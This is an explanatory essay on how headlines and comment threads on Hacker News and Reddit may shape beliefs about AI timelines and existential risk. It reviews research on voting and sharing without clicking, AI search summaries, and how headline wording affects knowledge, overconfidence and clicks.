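# How online discussion of headlines shapes beliefs about AI risk and timelines

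## How does a headline become a belief about AI?

A link aggregator is a website where users submit links, vote on them and comment under them. Hacker News and Reddit are two of the best known, and both host a lot of discussion about AI. Many readers encounter AI research and warnings about AI mainly as a title, a score and a few comments on these sites, and often never open the linked document. There is fairly strong evidence about how people behave on such sites in general, but much weaker evidence that this behaviour changes what anyone believes about AI, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second.

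### How the two sites work

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, started Hacker News in February 2007. Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he co-founded, still owns it. Anyone with an account can submit a link and a title, which appear in a list of new submissions. Other users can vote for a submission to give it points, and if it gets enough votes quickly, it reaches the front page, which is the same for everybody. Age lowers a story's rank, which depends on its points divided by a power of the time since submission, according to the site's FAQ. User flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes "overheated discussions" also affect rank, so the front page only partly reflects what users like.

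Users cannot downvote a story. Someone who thinks a warning about AI is nonsense can ignore the story, flag it (flags are for posts that break the rules or don't belong) or say so in the comments. Users can downvote comments once they have enough "karma", roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes. Replies appear under the comments they answer, and the site ranks comments the same way it ranks stories. Submitters can't attach an opinion to a link, so that nobody's remarks start out in a privileged place at the top. The first comment a newcomer reads is therefore there because other users voted for it, because it is recent, or because a moderator stepped in.

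Reddit dates from 2005 and is far bigger, with about 121 million daily users in 2025. Every post goes to a subreddit, a community on one topic with its own rules and moderators. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) explains that a user's front page draws on the subreddits they have joined, while a separate page called r/all mixes posts from everywhere. According to the same paper, aggregators mostly lack the friendships that organise a site like Facebook, and rely instead on users' votes to decide what each person sees.

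Reddit and Hacker News are laid out differently, which matters to anyone who wants to know what "the internet" thinks of an AI paper. Two Reddit users can have front pages with no posts in common, and two subreddits can discuss the same paper on the same day with hardly any overlap in readers. Hacker News isn't divided into separate communities, so everyone argues under the same link. The resulting thread shows the opinions of the people who took part, though it can easily be mistaken for the opinion of the technology industry.

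### Timelines, existential risk and the appeal of a number

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or superintelligence (ASI), which would do it far better than any person. AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People often discuss timelines and risk together, but they are separate questions. Someone can expect superintelligence in three years and think it will go very well, or expect it in fifty and think it will probably kill everyone.

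A forecast makes a good headline once somebody reduces it to a number. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. "AGI could arrive by 2030" and "AGI may not arrive this century" are both accurate headlines for that forecast. Readers who see only one will get a very different picture depending on which one it is, and they won't learn what the forecaster meant by AGI from either.

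Risk has the same problem. "10% chance of extinction" leaves out by when, from what kind of system and on what assumptions. Yet it is complete enough to argue about. People can repeat it, compare it with their own guess or call it absurd, all without opening anything, and that is probably a large part of why such figures travel so well. (This is an argument from the form of the titles. It would take an experiment to show that titles with a date or a percentage really do spread further than titles without one.)

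An aggregator's rules for titles can help a forecast's year spread. Hacker News tells submitters to use the original title unless it is misleading or linkbait, and to crop gratuitous numbers, so that "10 Ways To Do X" becomes "How To Do X". Meaningful numbers stay, as in the site's own example, "The 5 Platonic Solids". The year in a forecast is surely meaningful in that sense, so it stays in the title without the definitions and conditions given in the document.

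### Two threads from August 2026

An August 2026 Hacker News discussion (item 49435728) is a small example of a claim becoming distorted between an article and its comments. The article was about how much of Hacker News's front page AI takes up. It was almost certainly an update of *How much of HN is AI?* (2026), in which the security blogger lcamtuf examined the top five stories on each day of February. In that count, AI took four of the five places on two days and arguably all five on another, and only three days had no AI story in the top five. lcamtuf treated stories about AI separately from stories that AI had probably written, and used a detection tool called Pangram to find the second kind.

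One commenter complained that the August article was "categorizing with a pretty broad brush". The commenter had checked a random day and found that the stories it counted as AI were a post by Waymo, the driverless car company, about a new model, and a piece about scam advertisements in Apple News. The commenter wrote that this was hardly a "monoculture of LLM articles" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind chatbots). Another user replied that the article "already states that distinction", since its chart's legend had one colour for articles about AI and another for articles written by AI.

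The commenter seems to have opened the article and looked at the chart closely enough to pick out two entries, but they missed the legend. The reply may not have answered the complaint, since a third user seemed to think the dispute was over a different distinction, whether "AI" means more than language models. The exchange is evidence that a reader can open a page and still miss what it says, though not of how often this happens.

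The reply also followed the Hacker News guidelines, which ask users not to comment on whether someone read an article and suggest shortening any such accusation to "The article mentions that". The rule is a sensible way to keep discussion civil, but it means nobody can use the number of accusations to estimate how many commenters skipped the article.

In a second thread from the same month, a title misled people directly. For the project *How much of Hacker News is AI?* (2026), beekthos counted new submissions with the standalone word "AI" in the title. They made up 14.4% of titles so far in 2026, up from 10.9% in 2025. Several commenters had thought the title referred to how many posts AI had *written*. One called that reading "the point inferred from the title alone", and beekthos conceded that the wording should have been clearer. The comments cleared up the confusion within about two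 hours, but only for people who opened them.

Meanwhile, the discussion under the first article had turned to humanity's future. One user thought that if people reach ASI, they can use it to solve every other problem. Another imagined waiting in line to become biofuel. Others thought that progress had been slowing for a while or that AI felt like blockchain again, and one expected steady improvement with a rather undramatic end. None of these views follows from a count of front-page stories, but a reader who came for the count would have found a handful of strangers' opinions about timelines and existential risk, most of them a few sentences long. The thread doesn't show whether any reader's opinion changed.

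### The steps between a title and a belief

If online discussion of headlines does shape beliefs about AI, it presumably happens by some version of this route:

1. A person sees a title.
2. The person opens the link, or doesn't.
3. The person votes on the link or shares it.
4. The person reads some of the comments.
5. The person forms an idea of what other people think.
6. The person's own belief about AI changes.

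People skip steps and take them out of order. Many go straight to the comments, and a title alone might change a belief. This section separates the steps because each needs its own kind of evidence, and a strong finding about one can be very weak evidence about the next.

Logs are the best evidence of what people see, open, vote on and share. Outsiders can see a story's score but not who opened the link, so Glenski and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes on Reddit. They gathered about 1.8 million interactions from 309 registered users between August 2015 and July 2016. For 73% of the posts they voted on, these users had opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. The logs cover Reddit as a whole, and the researchers said they were studying how people browse and vote, not what they browse and vote on, so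 the study doesn't address AI specifically.

Even a good log is incomplete evidence of what people read. It can record that a page loaded but not whether anyone looked at a particular title on it, so Glenski and colleagues had to assume that people read at least part of what they loaded. A click doesn't prove that someone read the article, as the commenter who missed the legend shows. And a person who shares a link without first opening it from that platform may have already read the article on the newspaper's own site.

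Hacker News wants its users to upvote stories they find intellectually interesting, so an upvote on "AI will kill us all" might mean agreement, curiosity, or hope for a good argument in the comments. Researchers would have to ask the voters which they meant. They would also have to account for how few people vote. In the Reddit logs, about half the participants cast votes in less than 1% of their interactions.

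Comments are another kind of evidence, because they show what some people chose to write in public, often while annoyed with the person they were replying to. The person who joked about biofuel may put the risk of extinction at 50% or at zero. A researcher can gauge the mood of a thread by counting gloomy and cheerful comments, but needs something more, such as a survey of the same commenters, to learn what they believe. The count also leaves out people who read but never comment.

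Those silent readers still form an impression of what everyone else thinks, which researchers call the perceived opinion climate. It can be measured by asking people to guess, say, what share of Hacker News users expect AGI within ten years, then surveying the users and comparing the results. The guesses could be badly wrong. In the first August thread, users gave conflicting descriptions of the same site. One described it as being "in an extreme hype bubble around LLMs", and another claimed that almost everyone there uses AI all day to do their entire jobs. A third replied that plenty of developers don't, and a fourth spoke of a large silent majority for whom AI is almost completely pointless.

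Belief is the hardest step to establish, and for AI it is the one that matters. Establishing it takes a comparison and a survey question with a definite answer, such as the year by which a person expects AGI or the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In the cleanest design, researchers randomly assign people to see a title alone, the title with comments, the whole article or something irrelevant, and then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is an effect of what they saw. Asking again a few weeks later shows whether the effect lasted, since an answer that shifts right after reading may well shift back within days.

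Without random assignment, cause and effect are very hard to tell apart. People who already fear AI may be more likely to click on frightening titles, and people who think AI is all hype may look for threads that agree with them. A survey could find that regular readers of Hacker News expect AGI ten years sooner than the general public does, but that wouldn't show whether the site had changed their minds or had merely attracted people who work with computers.

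## How often do people react to links they have not opened?

People often react to links they have not opened, judging by evidence from Reddit, Facebook and Twitter (now X), though the rate depends heavily on what researchers count. Three figures are frequently cited: Reddit users voted on 73% of posts without opening them, Facebook users shared about 75% of links without clicking, and 59% of news articles on Twitter got no clicks. Averaging these figures makes no sense because the first is about votes, the second about shares and the third about articles. All three come from research on online behaviour in general, not on AI.

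### Voting before looking

Browser-extension logs collected by Glenski and colleagues show that volunteers opened neither the content nor the comments for 30,421 (73%) of the 41,540 posts they voted on. Some volunteers opened only the comments before voting, so the share of votes cast without opening the content itself must be at least 73%.

People varied widely in how often they looked at the content before voting. About 31% of voters did so less than a fifth of the time, while about 17% did so at least four-fifths of the time. The 73% figure pools everyone's votes, but a few very active users probably don't account for most of it, because Glenski and colleagues found no correlation between how much people voted and how often they voted without looking. They had expected frequent voters to look less often.

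Participants commonly skipped the content even when they weren't voting, and 84% of them opened nothing on more than half of the Reddit pages they loaded.

There are good reasons not to generalize from the 73% figure. The researchers recruited through posts on Reddit, so the sample was limited to people who read such posts and were willing to install a browser extension that tracked their clicks. The extension worked only in Firefox and Chrome and only while the person was signed in, so it would have missed an article that someone read on a phone before voting on a computer.

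The logs also include many pictures, which participants clicked to enlarge almost as often as they clicked on post titles (20.9% and 21.1% of clicks on links). Some Reddit posts are jokes or questions with nothing beyond the title, so it is reasonable to upvote them without opening them. Upvoting a sixty-page paper on AI risk because of its title is different, and the 73% figure doesn't separate the two kinds of vote.

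### Sharing before looking

The best-known evidence on sharing comes from *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person passed on the link without first opening it from Facebook. Sundar, who had assumed that people read and think about what they share, told his university, Penn State, that the result was "very scary".

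Meta, Facebook's owner, gave the researchers counts for each link, broken down by users' age, gender and political leaning, with random noise added to protect privacy. They could therefore estimate, for example, how many very liberal users had shared a link without clicking on it, but they couldn't see what any individual user did before or after sharing it.

Politically extreme links got more shares without clicks than neutral ones, and so did links that matched the sharer's own politics. Part of the pattern may be that people share links they agree with more in general, whether or not they click. The study sorted links by American party politics, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for AI headlines. It is plausible that people who already expect doom share doom headlines unread, and that people who think AI is hype do the same with headlines about hype.

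For 2,969 links that fact-checkers had rated false, the study gives figures of 76.94% for conservatives and 14.25% for liberals. Penn State explains that these are each group's portion of the roughly 41 million unclicked shares of those links, most of which came from conservative sites. The percentages don't measure how often either group clicks before sharing, though they are easy to misread that way.

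*Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021), an earlier paper on the same Facebook data, reported a much lower rate, with shares without clicks making up 42% of shares of the average American link. The rate is probably lower mostly because they calculated total shares by adding "shares" and "shares without clicks", as if the two did not overlap. Meta's *Private environment data tables* define "shares" as everyone who posted or reshared the link, which would include the people who didn't click. Likewise, according to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, shares exceed shares without clicks before noise is added to the data.

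If those definitions applied to the version that Bailey and colleagues used, they counted the unclicked shares twice in the total. Removing the duplicates gives 42.3/57.7, or about 73%, which is very close to the 75% that Sundar and colleagues found. This makes the higher figure more credible but doesn't independently confirm it, since both teams relied on Meta's counts. Facebook had also accidentally left half of its American users out of the data that Bailey and colleagues analysed.

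Both papers cover only widely shared links. Meta included only links that users had shared publicly about 100 times or more, and Snyder's university, NJIT, reports that the 2024 analysis used links with more than 2,395 shares. Such cut-offs can badly distort results. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared Meta's dataset with a representative panel of American desktop users for December 2018. Fake news got 10% of clicks in Meta's data and 2.5% in the panel, while other news got 38% and 24%, respectively. Nobody has shown that the cut-off distorts the rate of unread sharing in the same way, but the data would exclude an AI safety paper shared by only forty people.

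### Articles that nobody clicked

In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) studied links shared on Twitter to five news outlets (the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post) over a month in the summer of 2015. They used links shortened with bit.ly, which published the number of clicks on each link and which sites they came from. After merging links that led to the same article, they estimated that 59% of the articles had received no clicks from Twitter, a figure people often misquote.

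In the raw data, only 22% of articles had no clicks. The researchers had found their links in a random 1% sample of tweets, where an article with hundreds of shares is much more likely to turn up than an article with one. They corrected for this by giving each article a weight of

1 / (1 − 0.99^s)

where s is the number of times people shared it. An article with one share had a 1% chance of being in the sample, so it gets a weight of 100 and stands in for about a hundred others like it. An article with 100 shares had a 63% chance and gets a weight of about 1.6. The correction is sound, and the researchers checked it against a full collection of tweets linking to the New York Times. But it means that the 59% consists largely of obscure articles that hardly anyone shared, which are exactly the links that the Facebook data leave out.

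The unclicked articles accounted for only 15% of all shares. Every article the outlets posted from their official accounts got at least one click. The 2.8 million shares in the study led to 9.6 million clicks, or more than three clicks per share.

Glenski and colleagues misreport this result as showing that 59% of bit.ly links on Twitter "are shared without ever being read". The study counted only clicks from Twitter, so an article in the 59% may have had thousands of readers on the outlet's own site. The result also doesn't show that 59% of *people* share without reading, because bit.ly didn't record who clicked. The data do imply that for at least about 15% of shares, the sharer hadn't clicked on the article from Twitter, because nobody had. For the other 85%, the data don't show whether the sharer clicked.

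Holmstrom, Jonsson and colleagues (2019), in *Do we Read what we Share?*, ran a similar count for seven news sites. They found that links generally had more clicks than retweets, but many had more retweets than clicks, so some of the people (or bots) retweeting those links can't have clicked first.

The Facebook and Twitter ways of counting can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people share links to articles about AI. Seven share the same article, and six of those seven opened it on the site first. The other three each share a different article that nobody on the site ever opens.

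Counting shares, as Sundar and colleagues did, four out of ten were unread, or 40%. Counting articles, as Gabielkov and colleagues did, three out of four were unread, or 75%. (Anyone who put the unclicked shares into the total twice would get four out of fourteen, or 29%.)

Suppose instead that none of the seven opened the popular article, but one of their followers did. The rate of sharing without clicking rises to 100%, but the proportion of unclicked articles stays at 75%, because an article counts as clicked if anyone opens it. So a figure like the 59% from Twitter is compatible with both very careful and completely careless sharers.

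### Unclicked is not the same as unread

All of these studies use clicks as a stand-in for reading, which can go wrong in both directions.

Snyder acknowledged to NJIT that some people may have already read the article elsewhere. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, also mentions people who reshare something familiar without going back to it. In the example above, if three of the four people who didn't click had already read their articles elsewhere, only one of the ten shared an article without having read it.

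Other people click a link but don't read the article. News companies can detect this because they can see how far down the page a reader scrolls. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a study of a news app's paying readers, calls a click "canceled" if the person scrolled through less than 10% of the article or stayed for five seconds or less. The Reddit logs and the Facebook and Twitter counts don't include such a test. If two of the six people who clicked in the example closed the page at once, their shares should be counted as unread too.

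These data don't show which error is larger. The second may well be more serious for AI research, because a link to a paper often opens a page with only the abstract. Someone can glance at that page, go back and vote without having seen any results, and the logs would still record them as having opened the link first.

### What AI summaries did to clicks

The data on voting and sharing are all from 2020 or earlier. The newer evidence is about search engines, where people now often see an AI-written summary before any links. Reading the summary and leaving is not the same as voting on or sharing an unopened link, but the summaries do affect how many people reach the original document.

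The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension and tracked them for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension silently removed Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that usually appear above the search results. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview was hidden. People who could see the overview clicked no ordinary results in 72% of those searches, compared with 54% for the other group.

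The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that didn't trigger an overview, as expected if the overviews caused the effect. The whole effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. People who stopped seeing overviews were no less satisfied with their searches, and over 95% of participants didn't notice any change or weren't sure.

One might hope that the summaries only get rid of pointless visits, the kind where someone checks a date and leaves. In that case the remaining visits should be longer on average. Agarwal and Sen later reported that they weren't: people who did click spent about as much time on the sites whether or not they had seen an overview. (Their updated estimates of the main effects are slightly larger, with 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more searches without one.)

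Observational data show a difference in the same direction. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked 900 Americans, who clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview 1% of the time. The researchers make no causal claim, since the questions that trigger an overview may be ones that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

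That 15% is much lower than the 46% of searches that led to a click in the experiment when the overview was hidden, but the two figures again use different units. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) lists several published measures, including the share of searches that send someone to another site (31.1%), the average number of clicks per search (0.36) and the share of result pages with a click (15%). The UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. Comparing results with and without the summary within one study is far more informative than comparing these figures with each other.

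The losses vary by site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) examined how the overviews affected Wikipedia, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts the estimated loss at about 15% of traffic to English-language articles. The effect seems to be the opposite on Reddit, where *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that AI search increased engagement. The paper's explanation is that a short summary can answer a factual question but can't replace other people's experiences, so searchers who want those go on to the discussion. The increase was smaller when the AI search was more interactive and could answer follow-up questions.

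If the same pattern holds for searches about AI risk, fewer people will reach the paper and more will reach the Reddit thread about it, so the comments would matter more relative to the paper. This is only a guess, because none of these studies looked at those searches separately.

### Hacker News and stories about AI

None of these studies measured reading on Hacker News, and none gives a separate rate for stories about AI. The 73% figure is the share of votes that Reddit volunteers cast without opening the link, so it can't be cited as the share of Hacker News users who upvote AI papers unread.

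The true rate could be lower, because Hacker News has far fewer pictures and jokes than Reddit, and many of its users work in software and have a professional reason to open an article about AI. It could also be higher, because AI papers are long and technical, so people may skip them.

A blogger whose article reaches the Hacker News front page can compare the number of visitors from the site with the story's score. This is the same kind of evidence as the Twitter study and has the same weakness. A blogger who sees 10,000 visits and 500 points can't tell whether the 500 voters were among the visitors.

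Comments are an even bigger gap in the evidence. Glenski and colleagues chose not to collect what their volunteers wrote, because it could have identified them, and the Facebook and Twitter figures are about sharing. So none of the three main figures covers people who comment on an article without opening it. To find out how common that is on Hacker News, researchers would need volunteers who let them record which links they opened, how long they stayed and when they commented, with AI stories marked separately.

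## What does a reader learn, or think they learn, from a headline alone?

People who read only an article's headline can still learn something from it, though experiments suggest it isn't much. They may also feel better informed than they are. Psychologists use the term "subjective knowledge" for how much a person thinks they know, as distinct from what they can show they know. The experiments on both effects used stories about food, crime, cancer, investing and party politics, so they are evidence about headlines in general and not about AI.

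### What a preview teaches

Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019), in *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 990 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to read a Washington Post article about a survey on genetically modified (GM) food, to look at a mock Facebook feed of four previews that included one for that article, or to see nothing. Everyone then answered six factual questions about GM food and estimated how many they had got right. The article contained the answers to five of the questions, and the preview contained the answers to three.

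On those three questions, people who saw the feed averaged 1.32 correct answers, compared with 1.16 for people who saw nothing and 2.21 for people who read the article. So people learned something from the preview, but only one of the three questions showed a clear gain on its own. On the two questions whose answers appeared only in the article, about 70% of its readers were right, compared with about 30% of everyone else.

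The paper is easy to misread on overconfidence. Its abstract warns that people who read only previews think they know more than they do, which is true, but people who saw nothing at all overestimated themselves by more. Combining the paper's estimates for knowledge and overconfidence gives these averages:

| What people saw | Correct answers (of six) | Answers they thought were correct | Overestimate |
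|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Feed with a preview | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Full article | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The preview raised people's scores slightly but barely changed how much they thought they knew, so on average it made them less overconfident.

The exception was people with a high "need for affect", meaning that they seek out strong emotions. Among people who saw the feed, those with the lowest need for affect judged their scores accurately, while those with the highest overestimated theirs by a whole point. That difference is barely statistically significant, and people who had seen nothing overestimated by almost as much, 0.9 points. The experiment is good evidence that people who seek out strong emotions misjudge how little a preview has taught them, but it only weakly supports the idea that previews create an illusion of knowledge.

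However, *Illusion of knowledge through Facebook news?* (Schäfer, 2020) found that seeing many news posts made people feel more knowledgeable than they were, while full articles improved both their knowledge and their judgement of how much they knew. Perhaps a feed full of posts makes people feel informed when one preview among four does not. Schäfer also found that people's attitudes and behaviour were related to how much they thought they knew, not to how much they actually knew. If that holds for AI, someone who has scrolled past fifty headlines about superintelligence may argue about it as confidently as someone who has read the papers.

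### Headlines that mislead people who read on

A bad headline can also affect people who read the article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that were accurate but stressed a secondary point. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian undergraduates read made-up stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters, in which the rate had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much further over the long term. Half the students saw a headline with the main point ("Downward Trend in Burglary Rate"), and the other half saw one with the recent rise ("Number of Burglaries Going Up"). In a quiz afterwards, students who saw the main point in the headline scored 58%, and those who saw the recent rise scored 46%.

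Students in the experiment found it harder to remember the trend that the headline left out, but still drew sound conclusions from the article, according to a New Yorker account quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). The mismatch between headline and article was obvious enough that they noticed it and corrected for it.

The result was almost the reverse for opinion pieces, where headlines had no effect on what students remembered but did influence what they thought of the content. Big Think describes an article on fluoride that set a fictional man from a local citizens' association against major health organisations citing 50 years of research. Students read the same text under either "Fears of Fluoride in Drinking Water" or "Fluoride Beneficial in Drinking Water", and the headline swayed them. This is probably the closest of these tests to news about AI risk, where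 an article often quotes people who disagree but the headline has room for only one of them.

In a second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports with a photo of someone involved. They rated photos of victims and other innocent people more negatively when the headline was about the culprit. Both samples are small, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

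A larger pair of experiments partly replicates the finding about memory. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* used a real Cosmopolitan headline, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", about research that had found a modest link. The researchers randomly assigned 629 American adults to see this headline, a version phrased as a question or an accurate version, either alone or with the full article. Participants then answered three questions about the facts (recognition) and three that required applying those facts to a new case (comprehension).

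On a recognition test scored out of three, people who read the article outscored people who saw only the headline by 0.73 points when the headline was accurate, 0.67 when it was a question, and 0.01 when it was exaggerated. With the exaggerated headline, reading the article apparently didn't help people recognize its facts. The researchers' conclusion that corrections in the text can't undo the first impression seems too strong. Among people who read the full article, those with a clickbait headline did just as well on comprehension as those with an accurate one. The headlines also made no difference to whether people thought their own wine drinking put them at risk of skin cancer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,674 people and three different news topics, people again learned most from a full article with an accurate headline.

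Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), however, found in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* that clickbait headlines did not change how much people remembered, how much they trusted the media or how they felt about the two parties. They gave people the same news story about jobs under either a plain headline, such as "Trump economic policies working", or a clickbait one, such as "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!", with matching versions for the other party. According to the 2019 draft of the paper, they ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk and again with people who had clicked on an eye-catching Facebook advertisement, since those people might be more susceptible to clickbait. The clickbait headlines had no effect in either group.

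These results are compatible. The burglary headline pointed to the wrong trend and the wine headline overstated the risk, whereas Munger and colleagues mostly added an excitable phrase to a headline that made the same claim. Tone may do little harm to people who read on, and getting the main point wrong may do more. In that case, "You won't believe what this AI lab just found" would be a less harmful title than a sober one that misreports the result.

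Headlines can also change what people think of each other. Graham, Hillygus and Trexler (2024), in *Misleading Polls in the Media*, studied headlines that misrepresent polls to make the American public look incompetent. In two experiments with national samples, people who saw such headlines came to see the public as less fit for democratic citizenship.

### Sharing and feeling like an expert

Sharing a headline seems to make people feel more knowledgeable, though scrolling past it may not do so by much. Adrian Ward, Frank Zheng and Susan Broniarczyk ran six studies on this for their 2022 paper "I share, therefore I know?". UT Austin News' *Sharing on Social Media Makes Us Overconfident in Our Knowledge* (2022) describes the first, in which 98 undergraduates saw a set of online articles, with headlines such as "Red Meats Linked to Cancer", and could read them, share them, do both or neither.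 The researchers then measured what the students knew about each article and what they thought they knew. Reading raised both. Students also thought they knew more about the articles they shared, even ones they hadn't read.

That study is correlational, since the students chose what to share and may have picked topics they already felt they understood. To address this, researchers in another study first asked people how much they knew about various subjects, including cancer prevention, Broniarczyk told Texas Standard. People who then shared an article on cancer prevention came to think they knew more about cancer than people who didn't share it, again even if they hadn't read it.

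The same team had reported earlier, in *"Sharing without Reading" on Social Media Leads to Inflated Subjective Knowledge* (Zheng, Ward and Broniarczyk, 2017), that people who share articles without reading them overestimate how much they know. The team compared these people to carriers of a disease, because they spread information without absorbing it.

Ward and his colleagues think that sharing an article amounts to a public claim to know about its subject, and that people then come to believe their own claim. Three of the studies tested this by changing the conditions of sharing. According to PsyPost's *Sharing content online makes people feel more knowledgeable*, sharing did more to make people feel knowledgeable when they chose freely what to share, when they shared with close friends rather than strangers, and when others knew who they were.

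In the last study, 300 Facebook users read a beginner's guide to investing, and the researchers assigned some to share it on their own Facebook pages. Afterwards everyone divided an imaginary $10,000 of retirement savings between stocks and bonds, with a recommendation based on their age. People who had shared the guide were twice as likely to take more risk than recommended. Because the researchers decided who would share, this is evidence that sharing causes overconfidence and that the overconfidence affects decisions. But they had asked everyone to read the guide first, so the study doesn't show what happens when people share something they haven't read.

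It is doubtful how far this applies to Hacker News or Reddit, where most users post under pseudonyms to strangers, the conditions that weakened the effect. But someone who has used the same pseudonym for ten years may care about its reputation as much as their own. Submitting a link is also fairly rare compared with voting on one. Ward and his colleagues studied sharing, and a private upvote probably does much less to make a person feel like an expert.

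### Which headlines get clicks

Publishers often choose the headlines that get the most clicks. The best data on this come from Upworthy, a site known for headlines that held back the key fact. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for each story, and the site showed each visitor one of the most promising at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views.

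In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These relative changes are small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word raises it to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 views.

Because visitors saw the headlines at random, this is causal evidence that headlines affect clicks, but it is less certain that the negative word itself is responsible. Editors rewrote entire headlines, so the gloomier version might also have been more personal or more mysterious. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, but no adjustment can cover everything that makes a headline good. In one test, two headlines for the same story each had one negative word ("crushed" and "troubling"), but their click rates were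 1.10% and 0.66%, a far bigger difference than one negative word makes on average.

The word counts were crude too. The researchers' dictionary treated "kind" as a positive word in a headline that called something "Kind of Important". The main result held up with two other dictionaries, so mistakes like this probably don't explain it.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with sadness, fear and anger would all increase clicks. Sad words did, but fearful words reduced them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The study therefore doesn't support the popular idea that headlines about AI doom get clicks because they are frightening. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may affect sharing, which is public, more than clicking, which is private.

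Part of the data was faulty. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of Upworthy's tests, explained that from June 2013 to January 2014 the site had probably shown everybody one headline for a while and then switched to the next, instead of choosing at random for each visitor. Matias, Munger and colleagues reported in a formal correction that this may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22%. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Newer studies that use the archive, such as *TEA-Time* (2026), leave out the faulty period.

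*Linguistic effects on news headline success*, by a separate team (Gligorić and colleagues), compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and similarly found that negative emotion words increased clicks. Greater length and pronouns such as "I" and "she" also increased clicks, while "we" decreased them. These results also held without the faulty tests. But both teams used the same archive, so they can't show that readers of other sites, or readers today, behave the same way. Even on Upworthy, headlines got far fewer clicks in later years than in early ones, perhaps because readers got used to the style.

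The Upworthy Research Archive contains only total views and clicks for each version, so it can't show what anyone learned. It does show that publishers have a reason to choose headlines that get clicks rather than ones that give an accurate impression of the article. Hacker News's preference for original titles doesn't remove this incentive, because the publisher has already chosen the title by the time somebody submits the article.

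### Titles that claim a cause

A title can also affect the discussion underneath it. Shi and Morstatter (2026), in *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations*, studied Reddit titles with causal language, such as "How day trading made me poor". They used a language model to find these titles among 16.8 million posts from 2023, then matched each one with the most similar title without causal language that had the same subreddit, month, and emotional tone. They compared the discussions for 28,800 of these pairs.

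Posts with causal titles had slightly longer discussions, with longer chains of replies. The difference in length is easiest to see in the busiest threads. At the 99th percentile, posts with causal titles had 573 comments and the others had 504. Across the whole range, the difference was tiny. For any given number of comments, the share of threads with fewer comments differed between the two groups by at most 2.5 percentage points (the researchers report this maximum gap as D = 0.025).

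The emotional tone of the comments was about the same in both groups, but their content differed. In a small sample of 191 early replies that the researchers read, 44% of those under causal titles gave reasons or explanations, compared with 20% of those under the other titles.

Shi and Morstatter's results are correlational because nobody assigned titles to posts at random, though the researchers call their matching a "counterfactual experiment". One of their matched pairs is "The oven turned off due to power flickering" and "Food processor woes". The first title has a causal phrase, but readers also learn from it what went wrong, which could easily be why they had more to say. The researchers didn't match on title length or on who posted it. They also removed posts with web addresses in their text, and their examples are mostly people's own problems and questions, so the pattern may not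 hold for links to articles or papers.

If it does hold, the headline "AI use makes students worse at writing" might start a slightly better discussion than "AI use and student writing", even if the study found only a correlation. The commenters would then be giving thoughtful explanations for something that may not be true.

### The case for skimming

None of this makes it foolish to read headlines without opening the articles. The Hacker News front page lists 30 stories, and at ten minutes each they would take five hours. Most people don't read everything they open either. UT Austin News cites Reuters Institute data showing that 51% of people who "read" an online news story read all of it, 26% read part, and 22% looked at just the headline or a few lines. (Texas Standard turned this into the share of people who read an article before *sharing* it, which is a different claim.)

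A good headline also gives a skimmer most of what they need. Someone who reads only "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" gets the main point of that story, and has a better picture than someone who reads only "Number of Burglaries Going Up". But both headlines are true, like the two headlines for the same AGI forecast, and a skimmer can't tell whether the one they read gives the main point.

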